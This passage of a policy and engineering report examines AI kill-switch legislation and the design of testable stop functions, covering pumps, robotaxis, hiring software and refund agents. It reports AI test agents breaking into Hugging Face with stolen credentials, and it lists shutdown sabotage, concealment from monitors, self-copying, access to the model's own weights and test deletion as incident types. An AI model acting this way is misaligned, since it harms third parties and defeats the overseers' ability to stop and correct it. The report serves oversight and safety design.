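- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

Few companies will reach the revenue threshold, as Monique Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, points out in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. The threshold would also exempt a laboratory that built an extremely capable model but sold nothing, and a new company during its first year of sales, though one might expect a bill about dangerous models to cover both.

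The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions, including their thresholds, by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the model's capabilities and how the company releases the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

### What the companies would have to be able to do

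The Secretary would also have 90 days to issue rules requiring covered companies to maintain the technical ability to take four actions:

- stop inference, which means running the trained model to produce output
- end users' access
- suspend access for an account, a user or a "use pattern" that the company or the Secretary identifies as risky
- shut the system down

H.R. 9917 does not define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference, so a company could reasonably doubt whether it must be able to halt a training run. SB 1047 expressly included training.

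The bill requires the Secretary only to consider a graduated response, from slowing a system to switching it off, when writing the rules, although its sponsors describe it as establishing one. The milder steps it lists include limiting computing power, disabling one capability and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. While writing the rules, the Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Under SB 1047, the developer was to weigh that risk during the shutdown.

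### When the government could order a halt

The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The AI Kill Switch Act lists four kinds of incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
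- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario". Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without authorisation.

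Only the second kind requires harm. Read literally, the fourth could include a programming agent deleting a failing test when its user wanted the bug fixed. An order must be proportionate, so shutting down a model over one deleted test would be hard to defend. The company would still have to report the incident within 15 days.

The same definition may exclude the breach that the sponsors cite. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began inside an OpenAI test. Arguably, the agents were no longer in a test once they had reached another company's servers. The bill supports this reading by defining red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, but it does not define "other structured testing".

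Broadband Breakfast raises a second doubt, because the attack involved a model that OpenAI had not released. This is less of an obstacle, since the text defines covered technology by its computing cost alone and requires a covered company to be able to stop "a covered technology" of its own. A company that qualifies through the models it sells may therefore also have to be able to stop a model it has not released.

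The Anthropic case fits the power to order a halt even less well. A bypass of safeguards prompted the government's order, but the bypass was not in itself sabotage, concealment or a goal of the model's own, and according to Anthropic nobody had shown any harm. By contrast, the Frontier Act, a broader bill from July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That wording would let officials act before an incident but require them to predict one.

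After an order under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one.

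### Fines, and the absence of a test

A company that breaks the rules could face a fine of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it violates the emergency provisions. At the higher maximum, a company that only just meets the revenue threshold would owe a full year's covered revenue after 25 days.

The bill does not expressly require anyone to test the stop before an emergency. CISA must verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other review, but only after a company receives an order and confirms that it has obeyed. Within 180 days of enactment, CISA must also publish standards for shutting down covered systems. Those standards could describe tests but would be voluntary.

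A separate clause weakens the incentive to test. A violation does not count if a technical defect caused it and the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company that never tests its stop function has no known defects, so the 30 days do not begin. If the Secretary ordered a halt and the command failed because of an unnoticed software error, the clause as written would let the company repair the error three weeks later and owe nothing.

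The Secretary might be able to close this gap by rule, arguing that a company cannot "maintain" a capability it has never tried. Congress could close it more securely by writing a test into the bill, with a maximum stopping time and a required frequency. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring yearly independent audits starting in 2026.

### The Emergency Button and Stop Rogue AI bills

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler duty in September. His AI Emergency Button Act would require any advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but would let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul of Kentucky objected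 and proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected because he said it would cause delay. Representative Thomas Kean has also introduced kill-switch legislation in the House.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, concerns organisations with AI agents operating on their networks, whoever built the agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for finding every agent on a network, verifying who made it, monitoring it and revoking its access at any time. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. The standards would be guidance for other companies.

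Such standards might have helped Hugging Face, which could not tell whose agents had broken in. They would help less against an agent that hides its origin. FindLaw notes that OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws. An inventory of authorised agents would not have listed these agents, but real-time monitoring could still have flagged their behaviour.

| Proposal | What it would require | Who could decide on a halt | Position in early December 2026 |
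|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Ability to shut down training and the models a developer controls | The developer, under its own written conditions | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to stop inference, end or suspend access, and shut down | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security after a covered incident | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | A kill switch in advanced models | The company | Not passed; fast-track request blocked on 16 September |
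| Stop Rogue AI Act | Standards for finding agents and revoking their access | The organisation whose network the agent is on | Not passed; announced in September |
| Frontier Act | Audits and risk assessments | The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict development | Not passed; sponsors discussing changes |

The AI Kill Switch Act had at least eleven cosponsors by 5 October, two of them Republicans, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. Lieu wants a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when every unpassed bill lapses. If that fails, he could reintroduce it in the next Congress under better conditions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November. House Democrats have also elected Lieu to the fourth-highest post in their leadership. President Trump would still have to sign a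 bill, and in September he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

### Objections to requiring a stop

Some critics object to the duty to build a kill switch, even if no official could ever use it. Paul worried that the duty was too broad and asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The objection has some force against Kennedy's bill if "advanced" has no clear limit. The AI Kill Switch Act largely avoids this problem through its thresholds, because a hospital that uses a covered model to check prescriptions would not earn $500 million by offering the model to others.

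Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that a legal minimum tends to become the standard everyone aims for. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he warns that companies that might otherwise have competed on safety would do only what the law requires. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, expects competition to continue because developers who can shut down their agents will win customers and enter riskier markets. Customers seem to value this ability. TechTarget reports that some already write kill-switch provisions into their contracts.

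Beall's reply works best where customers can tell a good shutdown from a poor one. The bill would not help them much, because it exempts non-public information that companies submit from disclosure under freedom of information laws. Thierer's objection supports setting the minimum higher. If the minimum became a ceiling, requiring a timed, repeated test would do less damage than requiring only a "capability".

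A federal law can also set a legal ceiling by preventing states from demanding more. Lieu says he would reject a bill that did this. The Frontier Act, as introduced, would have barred states from adding duties on audits and incident reporting, though one of its sponsors proposed in November to keep state laws that offer stronger protections.

A shutdown function also gives attackers a target, because anyone who gained control of it could cut off thousands of businesses at once. Critics of a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" warned of a single point of failure. The bill's design partly reduces this risk. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would create no universal switch and give Homeland Security no direct access to developers' servers. Each company would still have to protect its own switch, and the bill sets no security standard for it.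 But companies that sell access to a model can already cut customers off, so the law would add less risk than it might seem to.

The duty is weakest against copies the developer does not control. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that a capable model could copy itself elsewhere to avoid being switched off. Anyone who has downloaded a model with published weights can keep running it even if the developer shuts it down on its own servers. Thierer also points out that American law does not govern Chinese systems.

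The sponsors reply that the present danger comes from models that companies do control. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu says that advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, are already hacking other companies. The bill also treats a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as an incident, which could allow a halt before a copy gets out. If a copy does get out, an order to the developer may achieve little, and the emergency power may not extend to a cloud company that unknowingly hosts the copy, because it applies only to "the covered entity at issue". SB 1047's duty on computing clusters would have been more useful in that case.

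### Objections to letting the government order one

Other objections concern the government's power to order a halt, and would not apply if companies alone decided when to use the switch, as Kennedy proposes. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters favoured requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, but support for requiring companies to have a shutdown switch does not imply support for letting the government order its use.

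Thierer mainly fears abuse. He considers the power extraordinarily dangerous because a government that can switch off an information service can also silence speech. The bill's clause on "use patterns" may be the strongest support for his view. After a covered incident, the Secretary could order a company to suspend a whole type of use, and the bill does not exempt asking questions about a particular subject.

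Supporters can point out that an incident must have occurred, the response must be proportionate, Congress must receive a report and a court can review the order. They also argue that the government has already shown it will act without such a law. Lieu's office calls the use of export rules against Anthropic's models "awkward" and wants a clear authority and process instead. Their argument is a good reply to the assumption that the government could not intervene if the bill were rejected. The bill would be better if orders expired after a fixed period unless a court renewed them, because under the present text the Secretary who issued an order also decides whether to reconsider it.

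Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who can trigger a kill switch, what it shuts off and when its use is justified. The AI Kill Switch Act does specify who gives the order and what actions it may include, but it is much less clear about when an order is justified. Ten deaths or $100 million in damage can be counted, though perhaps not quickly, but researchers may disagree about whether a model "concealed an intention" even with full access to its records.

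Officials would also need to know which intervention to order. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) distinguishes a malicious customer, whom a company can block by closing an account, from an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge. Stopping the escaped agent may require several broader interventions by different owners. Officials would first have to establish the source of the incident, the least disruptive way to halt it, who controls that means, and how to verify the result.

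This takes time, and Thierer doubts that the government could act fast enough to stop a cyberattack. The Hugging Face case supports his doubt, since OpenAI needed days to trace the agents to its own test. An order would be more useful in a long incident, or against a company that knows about the danger and refuses to act. Even then, as DW observes, the government would rely on the company to cooperate, although fines of $20 million a day give the company a reason to do so.

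Finally, a halt can harm people who had nothing to do with the incident. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this problem for businesses whose operations depend on a single model. The sponsors point to the graduated response, which includes the option of moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. But an earlier version may share the fault, and a backup helps only if it has been prepared beforehand. The bill does not require the company to notify users until after the order arrives, so a hospital that depends on a covered model would have to arrange its own fallback in advance.

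## Writing the requirement so that it can be tested

Article 14's phrase about coming to a halt in a safe state is too vague to test directly. Suppose an engineer presses stop, and a machine slows down over two minutes and then stands still with its motors live. One assessor might pass it and another fail it, and both could defend their reading. The provider has to replace the phrase with criteria that a system clearly meets or fails in a test.

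A usable requirement answers seven questions. The table gives vague and testable answers for an invented warehouse robot.

| Question | Vague answer | Testable answer |
|---|---|---|
| What stops? | The robot | The drive motors and the lifting arm; the lights and radio stay on |
| Who may stop it? | Authorised staff | Anyone on the warehouse floor, without asking |
| On what trigger? | Dangerous behaviour | A press of any red button, or a person within one metre while the robot is moving |
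| Within what time? | Promptly | At a standstill within 1.5 seconds of the trigger, carrying a full load |
| Into what state? | Safe | Brakes on, motor power off, load no more than 5 cm from where it stopped |
| What records remain? | Appropriate logs | The trigger, the times of trigger and standstill, and the software version, for one year |
| What does restart require? | Approval | A supervisor inspects the robot and turns a key on the robot itself |

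A testable requirement can still be wrong. If the table left out the position of the load, a robot that always stopped within 1.5 seconds could pass even if it dropped a crate on someone's foot. Whoever writes the requirement therefore has to know how the system behaves as it stops, how quickly harm develops, and what could still go wrong after the stop.

### Three ways to stop a machine

Machinery engineers classify stops by what happens to the power. The international standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, from a maker of robot arms, summarises:

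- Category 0 removes power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to rest in a controlled way and then removes power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to rest in a controlled way and leaves the power on.

Category 0 is usually the safest choice when the control software itself may be faulty, because the stop does not depend on that software. Its drawback is that the remaining motion is uncontrolled. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, a robot arm can leave its programmed path during a category 0 stop because each joint brakes as fast as it can. Other machines coast, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns users to keep everyone out of the danger area until a coasting machine has come to rest.

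Category 1 is safer where a sudden loss of power would create a new hazard, or where the motor can brake a heavy moving part faster than friction would. A robot arm stays on its path during this kind of stop. However, the controlled phase may depend on the same equipment that has gone wrong, and Schneider Electric cautions that this phase is not safety-relevant. A timer can limit this problem by cutting the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the machine has stopped. *Stop Category*, by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, describes category 1 as a time-delayed disconnection of this kind.

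Category 2 suits a planned interruption, such as a change of operating mode. The motors stay powered, so the machine can hold a load in position and resume quickly. But a powered motor can move again if it receives a faulty command, and wenglor rules out category 2 for shutdowns when there is danger. According to Schneider Electric's summary of the emergency-stop standard ISO 13850, the choice of category depends on the risk assessment and on what the machine has to do.

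These categories do not apply to software, but software designers face a similar choice. Revoking an AI agent's passwords immediately resembles category 0 and may leave a payment half made. Letting the agent complete or reverse the payment before revoking its passwords resembles category 1. Pausing the agent while its passwords remain valid resembles category 2 and would be a poor response if an attacker might be controlling the agent.

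### Dividing up the time before harm

An invented example shows how to set a time limit. An AI controller adjusts the speed of the pumps that send a town's water through a main to a hilltop reservoir. A fault makes the controller run the pumps too fast, the pressure rises, and the main bursts 180 seconds after the fault begins. The stop time budget is therefore 180 seconds, and every step from detection to standstill has to fit within it.

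| Step | Seconds needed | Seconds since the fault began |
|---|---|---|
| Software detects the abnormal pressure | 40 | 40 |
| The alarm reaches an operator | 5 | 45 |
| The operator decides to stop the pumps | 60 | 105 |
| The command reaches the pumps | 5 | 110 |
| The pumps slow to a standstill | 45 | 155 |
| Margin | 25 | 180 |

The pumps need 45 seconds because the water in the main has momentum. Cutting their power at full speed would change the flow abruptly and send a pressure surge along the main, which could burst it. The pumps therefore need a category 1 stop.

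A supplier that starts the clock when the operator presses the button would report a stopping time of 50 seconds. That figure is correct, but it omits the 105 seconds between the fault and the button press. A requirement should state when the clock starts, and for a hazard like this one it should start with the fault.

The 25-second margin disappears if the operator takes 90 seconds to decide instead of 60, because the pumps then come to rest at 185 seconds, five seconds after the burst. The real outcome might be better, because the pressure starts to fall before the pumps stop completely, but a utility should not rely on that unless it has measured it. If 60 seconds is a typical decision time rather than a slow one, half of all decisions could take longer, which would make the budget unreliable. Only trials with operators can show how much longer they take.

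It is easy to underestimate how long a stop command takes to arrive. *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met*, a post on the practitioner blog tianpan.co, describes stop commands that pass through several systems, some of which check for new settings only at intervals. If the town's pumps checked once a minute, the five-second step could take 60 seconds, raising the total to 210 seconds. The main would then burst half a minute before the pumps stopped.

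The blog recommends measuring the delay from the key press to the end of the activity and writing the result next to the instruction to stop. Operators then know when to give up waiting and try something else. The pump instructions might tell the operator to press the separately wired button on the same desk if the pumps have not begun to slow within ten seconds.

To prevent the burst, the stop command must leave the control room within 130 seconds of the fault, because the command takes five seconds and the pumps need another 45 to stop. That gives the operator 85 seconds after the alarm arrives. The utility could add a device that sends the command automatically if nobody has responded after 60 seconds. This would protect the town when the operator is away from the desk, but it would also cause some unnecessary stops after false alarms.

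### A safe state that was wrong for the situation

Stopping in time does not help if the system then does something dangerous. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it moved off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

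The details come from an investigation that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. It includes a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. After a collision, the car's software could order an emergency stop or a milder "outermost lane stop", which moves the car to the edge of the road. Its sensors had lost track of the pedestrian's position, so the software wrongly registered a side impact and selected the milder response.

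The car was already in the outermost lane, which should have satisfied the requirement. But the software's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and the car drove on. It stopped only after the trapped pedestrian made its wheels turn unevenly, which the software treated as a malfunction. The software never identified a person under the car.

The car was pulling over to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that this state does not necessarily carry the lowest possible risk, and that the industry document defining the term excludes safety from its scope. He argues that after a collision the car should not move until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is known, including anyone underneath it.

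The car would probably not have had to wait long for remote staff, who connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. One of them later said they had seen the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet. A requirement that the car stay still until a remote operator releases it would have given the staff a chance to keep it stopped.

Pulling over makes sense after an ordinary breakdown, since a car stopped in a lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Koopman suggests that public criticism of Cruise's stranded cars may have influenced the design. A single safe state cannot cover both a breakdown and a collision with a person, so the specification needs one for each kind of trigger, and a default for when the system cannot tell them apart. The default should be the state that does the least permanent damage if it is wrong. Here that means staying still,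 because moving unnecessarily may kill someone, while waiting unnecessarily blocks a lane for a while.

The case also shows why a specification needs numbers. Exponent wrote that the detected malfunction led to an "immediate stop", but the car took another three seconds to come to rest. Koopman notes that Cruise described that mode as "gradually slowing to a stop". Without a time or distance, both phrases could describe the same movement.

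Cruise paid for the investigation, and the published version has many redactions. Koopman recommends assuming it presents the company as favourably as possible. Its account of the second movement is still credible because it counts against Cruise.

### Hand-over times in the UN rules

UN Regulation No. 157 sets a more cautious rule for movement after a stop. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-type roads while a driver stays ready to take over. When the system can no longer continue, it signals the driver to take control. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the signal. After a severe failure, the manoeuvre may begin at once.

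In the basic manoeuvre, the car slows down in its lane with its hazard lights on and a target deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared. Once stopped, it must not move off without manual input. The driver can use the automated system again only after restarting the vehicle. The Cruise taxi, by contrast, could move again without anyone's approval.

A car travelling at 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows for these systems, covers about 360 metres during the ten-second wait for the driver if it does not slow down. Braking at the target rate then takes another nine seconds and about 160 metres, so the whole sequence takes 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre.

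The system therefore cannot use a hand-over to avoid an obstacle 100 metres ahead, and the regulation covers emergency braking separately. For events that the system can foresee, such as the end of the motorway, it must request a hand-over early enough for the car to stop before that point even if the driver never responds. This is the same backward calculation as in the pump example.

A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so hand-over times do not apply to it, but the rule about manual input does if a remote operator takes the driver's place. A testable version of that rule would require the wheels to stay still after contact with a person or an unidentified object until an operator has checked every camera view and released the car.

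### Making the safe state last

The train at Lac-Mégantic, held partly by its air brakes, stood on the hill for about two hours before it ran away. Throughout that time it would have met a requirement to come to a halt.

Canada's Transportation Safety Board found that the engineer had applied seven hand brakes, but the train needed at least 17 and possibly as many as 26. The railway's rules required the hand brakes to hold the train on their own, and required a test to confirm that they did. The engineer carried out the test with the locomotive's air brakes still on. The train did not move, so the hand brakes appeared to be sufficient.

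A specification should state how long the safe state has to last and what it must not depend on. The test must then take those things away. If a town's pumps have to stay stopped without mains electricity, an engineer should check this with the electricity off. A test of an AI agent should continue after the agent stops, because some servers automatically restart stopped programs. The tester should restart the server and check whether the agent starts again.

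### Candidates who already have a score

After an employer switches off hiring software, the scores it has already produced continue to affect people. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) offers 488 guiding questions, developed with staff from a bank's software and compliance departments, to help providers of such software comply with the AI Act. One concerns what happens to the cases a system has already processed when a malfunction halts it.

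Suppose an update on Monday makes a program misread foreign qualifications. Staff notice on Thursday and halt the program. By then it has scored 1,800 applicants, who are at different stages of the process.

| Position when the program halts | Applicants | What the specification requires |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a decision | 1,250 | Staff hide the scores and reassess everyone |
| Rejected | 400 | The employer reopens the applications, tells the applicants and reassesses them before filling any post |
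| Invited to interview | 150 | The invitations stand, but interviewers do not see the scores |

The employer has to draw up the shortlist again; correcting only the scores of people with foreign qualifications is not enough. The program ranks applicants against one another, so when it wrongly marked someone down, someone else moved up. If the employer has already hired someone, it may be unable to undo the harm completely.

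A time budget can help here too. In hiring, a delay before sending rejection letters may protect more people than a faster stop button. If the employer held every letter for five days, none of the 400 rejected applicants would have received one by the time staff discovered the fault. Punzi and colleagues ask providers what limits on delay or workload they need to guarantee timely human intervention, and whether a recorded risk should automatically freeze new decisions until a person has reviewed the risk.

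The employer can identify the affected applicants only if its records show which version of the program scored each one. This is harder when the program relies on another company's AI model, which may change in ways the employer doesn't control. Punzi and colleagues therefore ask whether the logs record each use of an outside model and its version. They also ask how a provider would prove that a suspension happened without undue delay, and suggest recording the time between the first warning and the suspension.

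The guiding questions help a provider find gaps, but they do not set pass marks, so a company could answer all of them honestly and still describe a poor stop function. Punzi and colleagues have also not yet evaluated the questions with users of real recruitment systems. To make a question testable, the provider has to add a result and a limit. For example, the question about cases already processed could become a requirement that, within one hour of a halt, staff can list every applicant scored since the fault began and block every unsent rejection.

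The requirement needs to be just as precise about restarting. Perez recounts that Anthropic restored access to its two withdrawn models in stages, and the employer could do something similar. It could first require the corrected program to match the agreed assessments of 200 past applications, then use it for one vacancy before using it for the rest.

### A model specification for the pump controller

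The specification below applies these points to the town's pumps. All its values are invented, and a real utility would have to derive its own from its pipes, pumps and staffing. The specification assumes the reservoir always holds at least six hours' supply while the AI controller is in use, so stopping the pumps does not leave homes or fire hydrants without water.

| Item | Requirement | The test fails if |
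|---|---|---|
| What stops | Both main pumps stop, and neither accepts further commands from the AI controller. Sensors, alarms and logs keep running. | Either pump responds to the controller after the stop |
| Who may stop it | Any operator in the control room, or any worker in the pump house, without approval | Anyone in these groups needs a second person or a password |
| Trigger | The alarm reaches an operator within 45 seconds of a fault that could burst the main | The alarm arrives later or not at all |
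| Automatic stop | A separate device sends the stop command 60 seconds after the alarm, unless an operator has confirmed normal pressure on an independent gauge | The command has not left by 105 seconds after the fault |
| Time limit | The pumps are at rest within 50 seconds of the command and 155 seconds of the fault | Any trial exceeds either limit |
| Type of stop | Category 1: the separate device slows the pumps over 45 seconds, then cuts their power | The power stays on, or a pressure surge exceeds the main's rated limit |
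| Safe state | The pumps have no power, the non-return valves are closed, and the reservoir supplies the town at 2 bar or more | Any of these conditions is missing |
| Holding time | The safe state lasts six hours without mains electricity, the data network or the AI controller. Staff can then run the pumps by hand. | A pump restarts, the pressure falls below 2 bar, or manual operation does not work |
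| Records | A separate computer keeps the times of the fault, alarm, decision, command and standstill, the name of anyone who acted, the software version and the pressure readings, for five years | An engineer cannot reconstruct the event without the AI controller's own files |
| Restart | An engineer finds the cause, inspects the main and repeats the stop test. The engineer and the shift manager both sign. The AI controller then runs one pump for 24 hours before it runs both. | The controller can regain either pump without both signatures |
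| Changes | The utility recalculates the time budget before changing the pumps, pipes, software, network or staffing | A change takes effect before the new calculation |

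## Building the stop and deciding what sets it off

An operator can stop the town's pumps by cutting power to two motors in one building. But an AI agent's program, model and tools usually run on different machines, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) puts it. Whoever builds the stop has to decide where to apply it, how it will work and what will set it off.

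Agents often keep running because nobody has built a way to stop them. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 of them. In about 80% of these, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly technical for agents and physically dangerous systems, and mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms. The figures are rough because they rest on the models' judgements about what could have happened.

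### Six places to stop an agent

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent's program runs on a server the shop rents. It sends each case to a model in its developer's data centre, receives a request to pay or refuse, and passes approved payments to a payment service. One afternoon the agent starts refunding customers who have returned nothing. By the time staff notice, 300 payments of $40 each are waiting in a queue that the payment service will send at six o'clock.

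| Stop site | Who controls it | What a halt there ends | What it leaves running | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer, who can retrain or withdraw it; users can only ask it to stop | The faulty behaviour, if the model complies or the developer withdraws it | The agent's program, its tools and the queue | Every customer, if the developer withdraws the model |
| Tool interfaces | The shop and the payment service | New payments, and queued ones if the service cancels them | The agent, which can still use its other tools | Any other program that uses the same password |
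| Server running the agent's program | The shop and its hosting company | The agent's next step | The queue, and any copy of the agent on another server | Other programs on that server |
| Servers running the model | The developer or a cloud company | Output for one job, one customer or everyone | The agent's program, which may switch to another model | Other customers, if the halt is broad |
| Chips | The data-centre operator | All computing on those chips | The agent's program, the queue, and copies of the model elsewhere | Every other job on those chips |
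| Power | The data-centre operator and the electricity supplier | Everything in the building, once backup power is also off | Everything outside the building, including the queue | Unrelated customers, and possibly alarms and records |

Only a halt at the payment service saves the $12,000, because the queued payments will go through even if the agent stops. The shop should cancel the queue first, then block the agent's access to payments, and then stop its program. Asking the model to stop would depend on its cooperation, and withdrawing the model would affect every other customer. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model under Article 93 of the AI Act, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), but that would be out of proportion to some wrong refunds.

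A stop at a given site can also be narrow or broad. Feldgoise and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, give the examples of disconnecting one chip or a whole data centre. They add that an operator can also intervene in the network, by blocking a single address or cutting the connections between many. The party with technical control may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system, so a shop that wants a stop at the payment service needs to arrange it with that service beforehand.

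Chip-level stops are meant for much larger dangers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches and limits on connections between chips among the controls data centres could use. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid operating licence. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to coordinate, since a licence requirement in one country would not affect chips elsewhere that lack it.

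Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every site where a halt is possible, and an emergency power to order a halt at the infrastructure level. The duty makes sense for an agent that may have copied itself or started work elsewhere, because a single stop could miss some of the activity. The duty's cost would be harder to justify for the refund agent, which the shop can contain by controlling payments.

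### How the main mechanisms work

An *approval step* holds an action until someone agrees to it. When the agent requests a refund, the program that has the payment password stores the request and shows a member of staff the customer, the amount and the evidence of a return. It makes the payment only if that person approves. If nobody answers, the request should expire. The program must carry out exactly what the person approved, so a later change to the amount needs a new approval.

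Software can do some of this checking. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, an optional "auto-review" mode has a second model examine actions that need elevated permissions before they take effect, and either block risky ones or ask the user to confirm them. In preliminary experiments on runs from the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Approval suits actions that can wait, such as refunds, but not steering corrections.

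*Withdrawing credentials* removes the passwords or digital keys that give an agent access to its tools. The operator marks the agent's key as invalid, and the payment service refuses the next request that uses it. The service should also close any connection the agent opened with that key. A key that expires after ten minutes unless the shop renews it gives some protection even if nobody revokes it.

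Each agent needs its own key. If the refund agent shares one with the shop's accounting software, staff may hesitate to revoke it during business hours because that would cut off the accounting software too. OpenAI removed a credential shared by many of its research jobs after test agents misused it in mid-2026. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company claims that the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it, but a buyer should ask for a test.

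*Ending a session* stops one continuing conversation or task. For some of its models, OpenAI monitors customers' agents and can refuse further requests in a conversation that looks dangerous. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* tells customers to respond to a refusal by stopping the sending out of the agent's actions, avoiding automatic retries, keeping the records, and having a person compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. There is no general way to resume the conversation.

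The customer still has to build part of this stop. Automatic blocking works only for requests that preserve the conversation's context in certain ways. Some other requests can trigger an alert but not a block, and the system does not monitor requests made through OpenAI's Chat Completions interface. An alert that records a pause confirms only that OpenAI has registered a block, so the customer must check whether the agent's own program has stopped. Monitoring runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may be complete before the alert is raised.

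An *automatic cut-off* applies a fixed limit. Before each payment, a counter adds the amount to the day's total and refuses the payment if that would bring the total above, say, $2,000. With this limit, the shop could have lost at most 50 of the refund agent's $40 payments that day, instead of 300. The counter has to be outside the agent's control and cover all its copies together, or five copies with separate limits could spend $10,000 a day.

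A *watchdog timer* detects a system that has stopped responding. Suppose a separate timer on a warehouse robot counts down from 0.3 seconds, and the robot's control program resets it every 0.1 seconds. If the program freezes, the timer reaches zero and the brakes engage. But a program that is steering the robot towards a wall could still reset the timer on schedule. Designers can reduce this problem by allowing a reset only after the program passes checks, such as whether its camera images are recent.

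A shield is a form of *fallback*: a small program that checks a controller's commands and replaces those that would break a rule. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains how to find the latest moment at which a shield can still correct a mistake. For the rule "do not hit a wall", the designer first identifies the set F of positions and speeds at which the robot is not touching a wall, then calculates a smaller set, W, from which the robot can keep obeying the rule whatever happens around it.

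A robot that needs three metres to brake but is two metres from a wall is in F, because it has not hit anything yet, but outside W, because it can no longer avoid a collision. The shield therefore lets a command through only if the robot's next state will be in W, and otherwise substitutes a safe command such as braking. This works well when engineers can state the rule exactly and predict the machine's motion. A shield for hiring software would be much harder to write, because nobody can list every state in which the software treats an applicant fairly.

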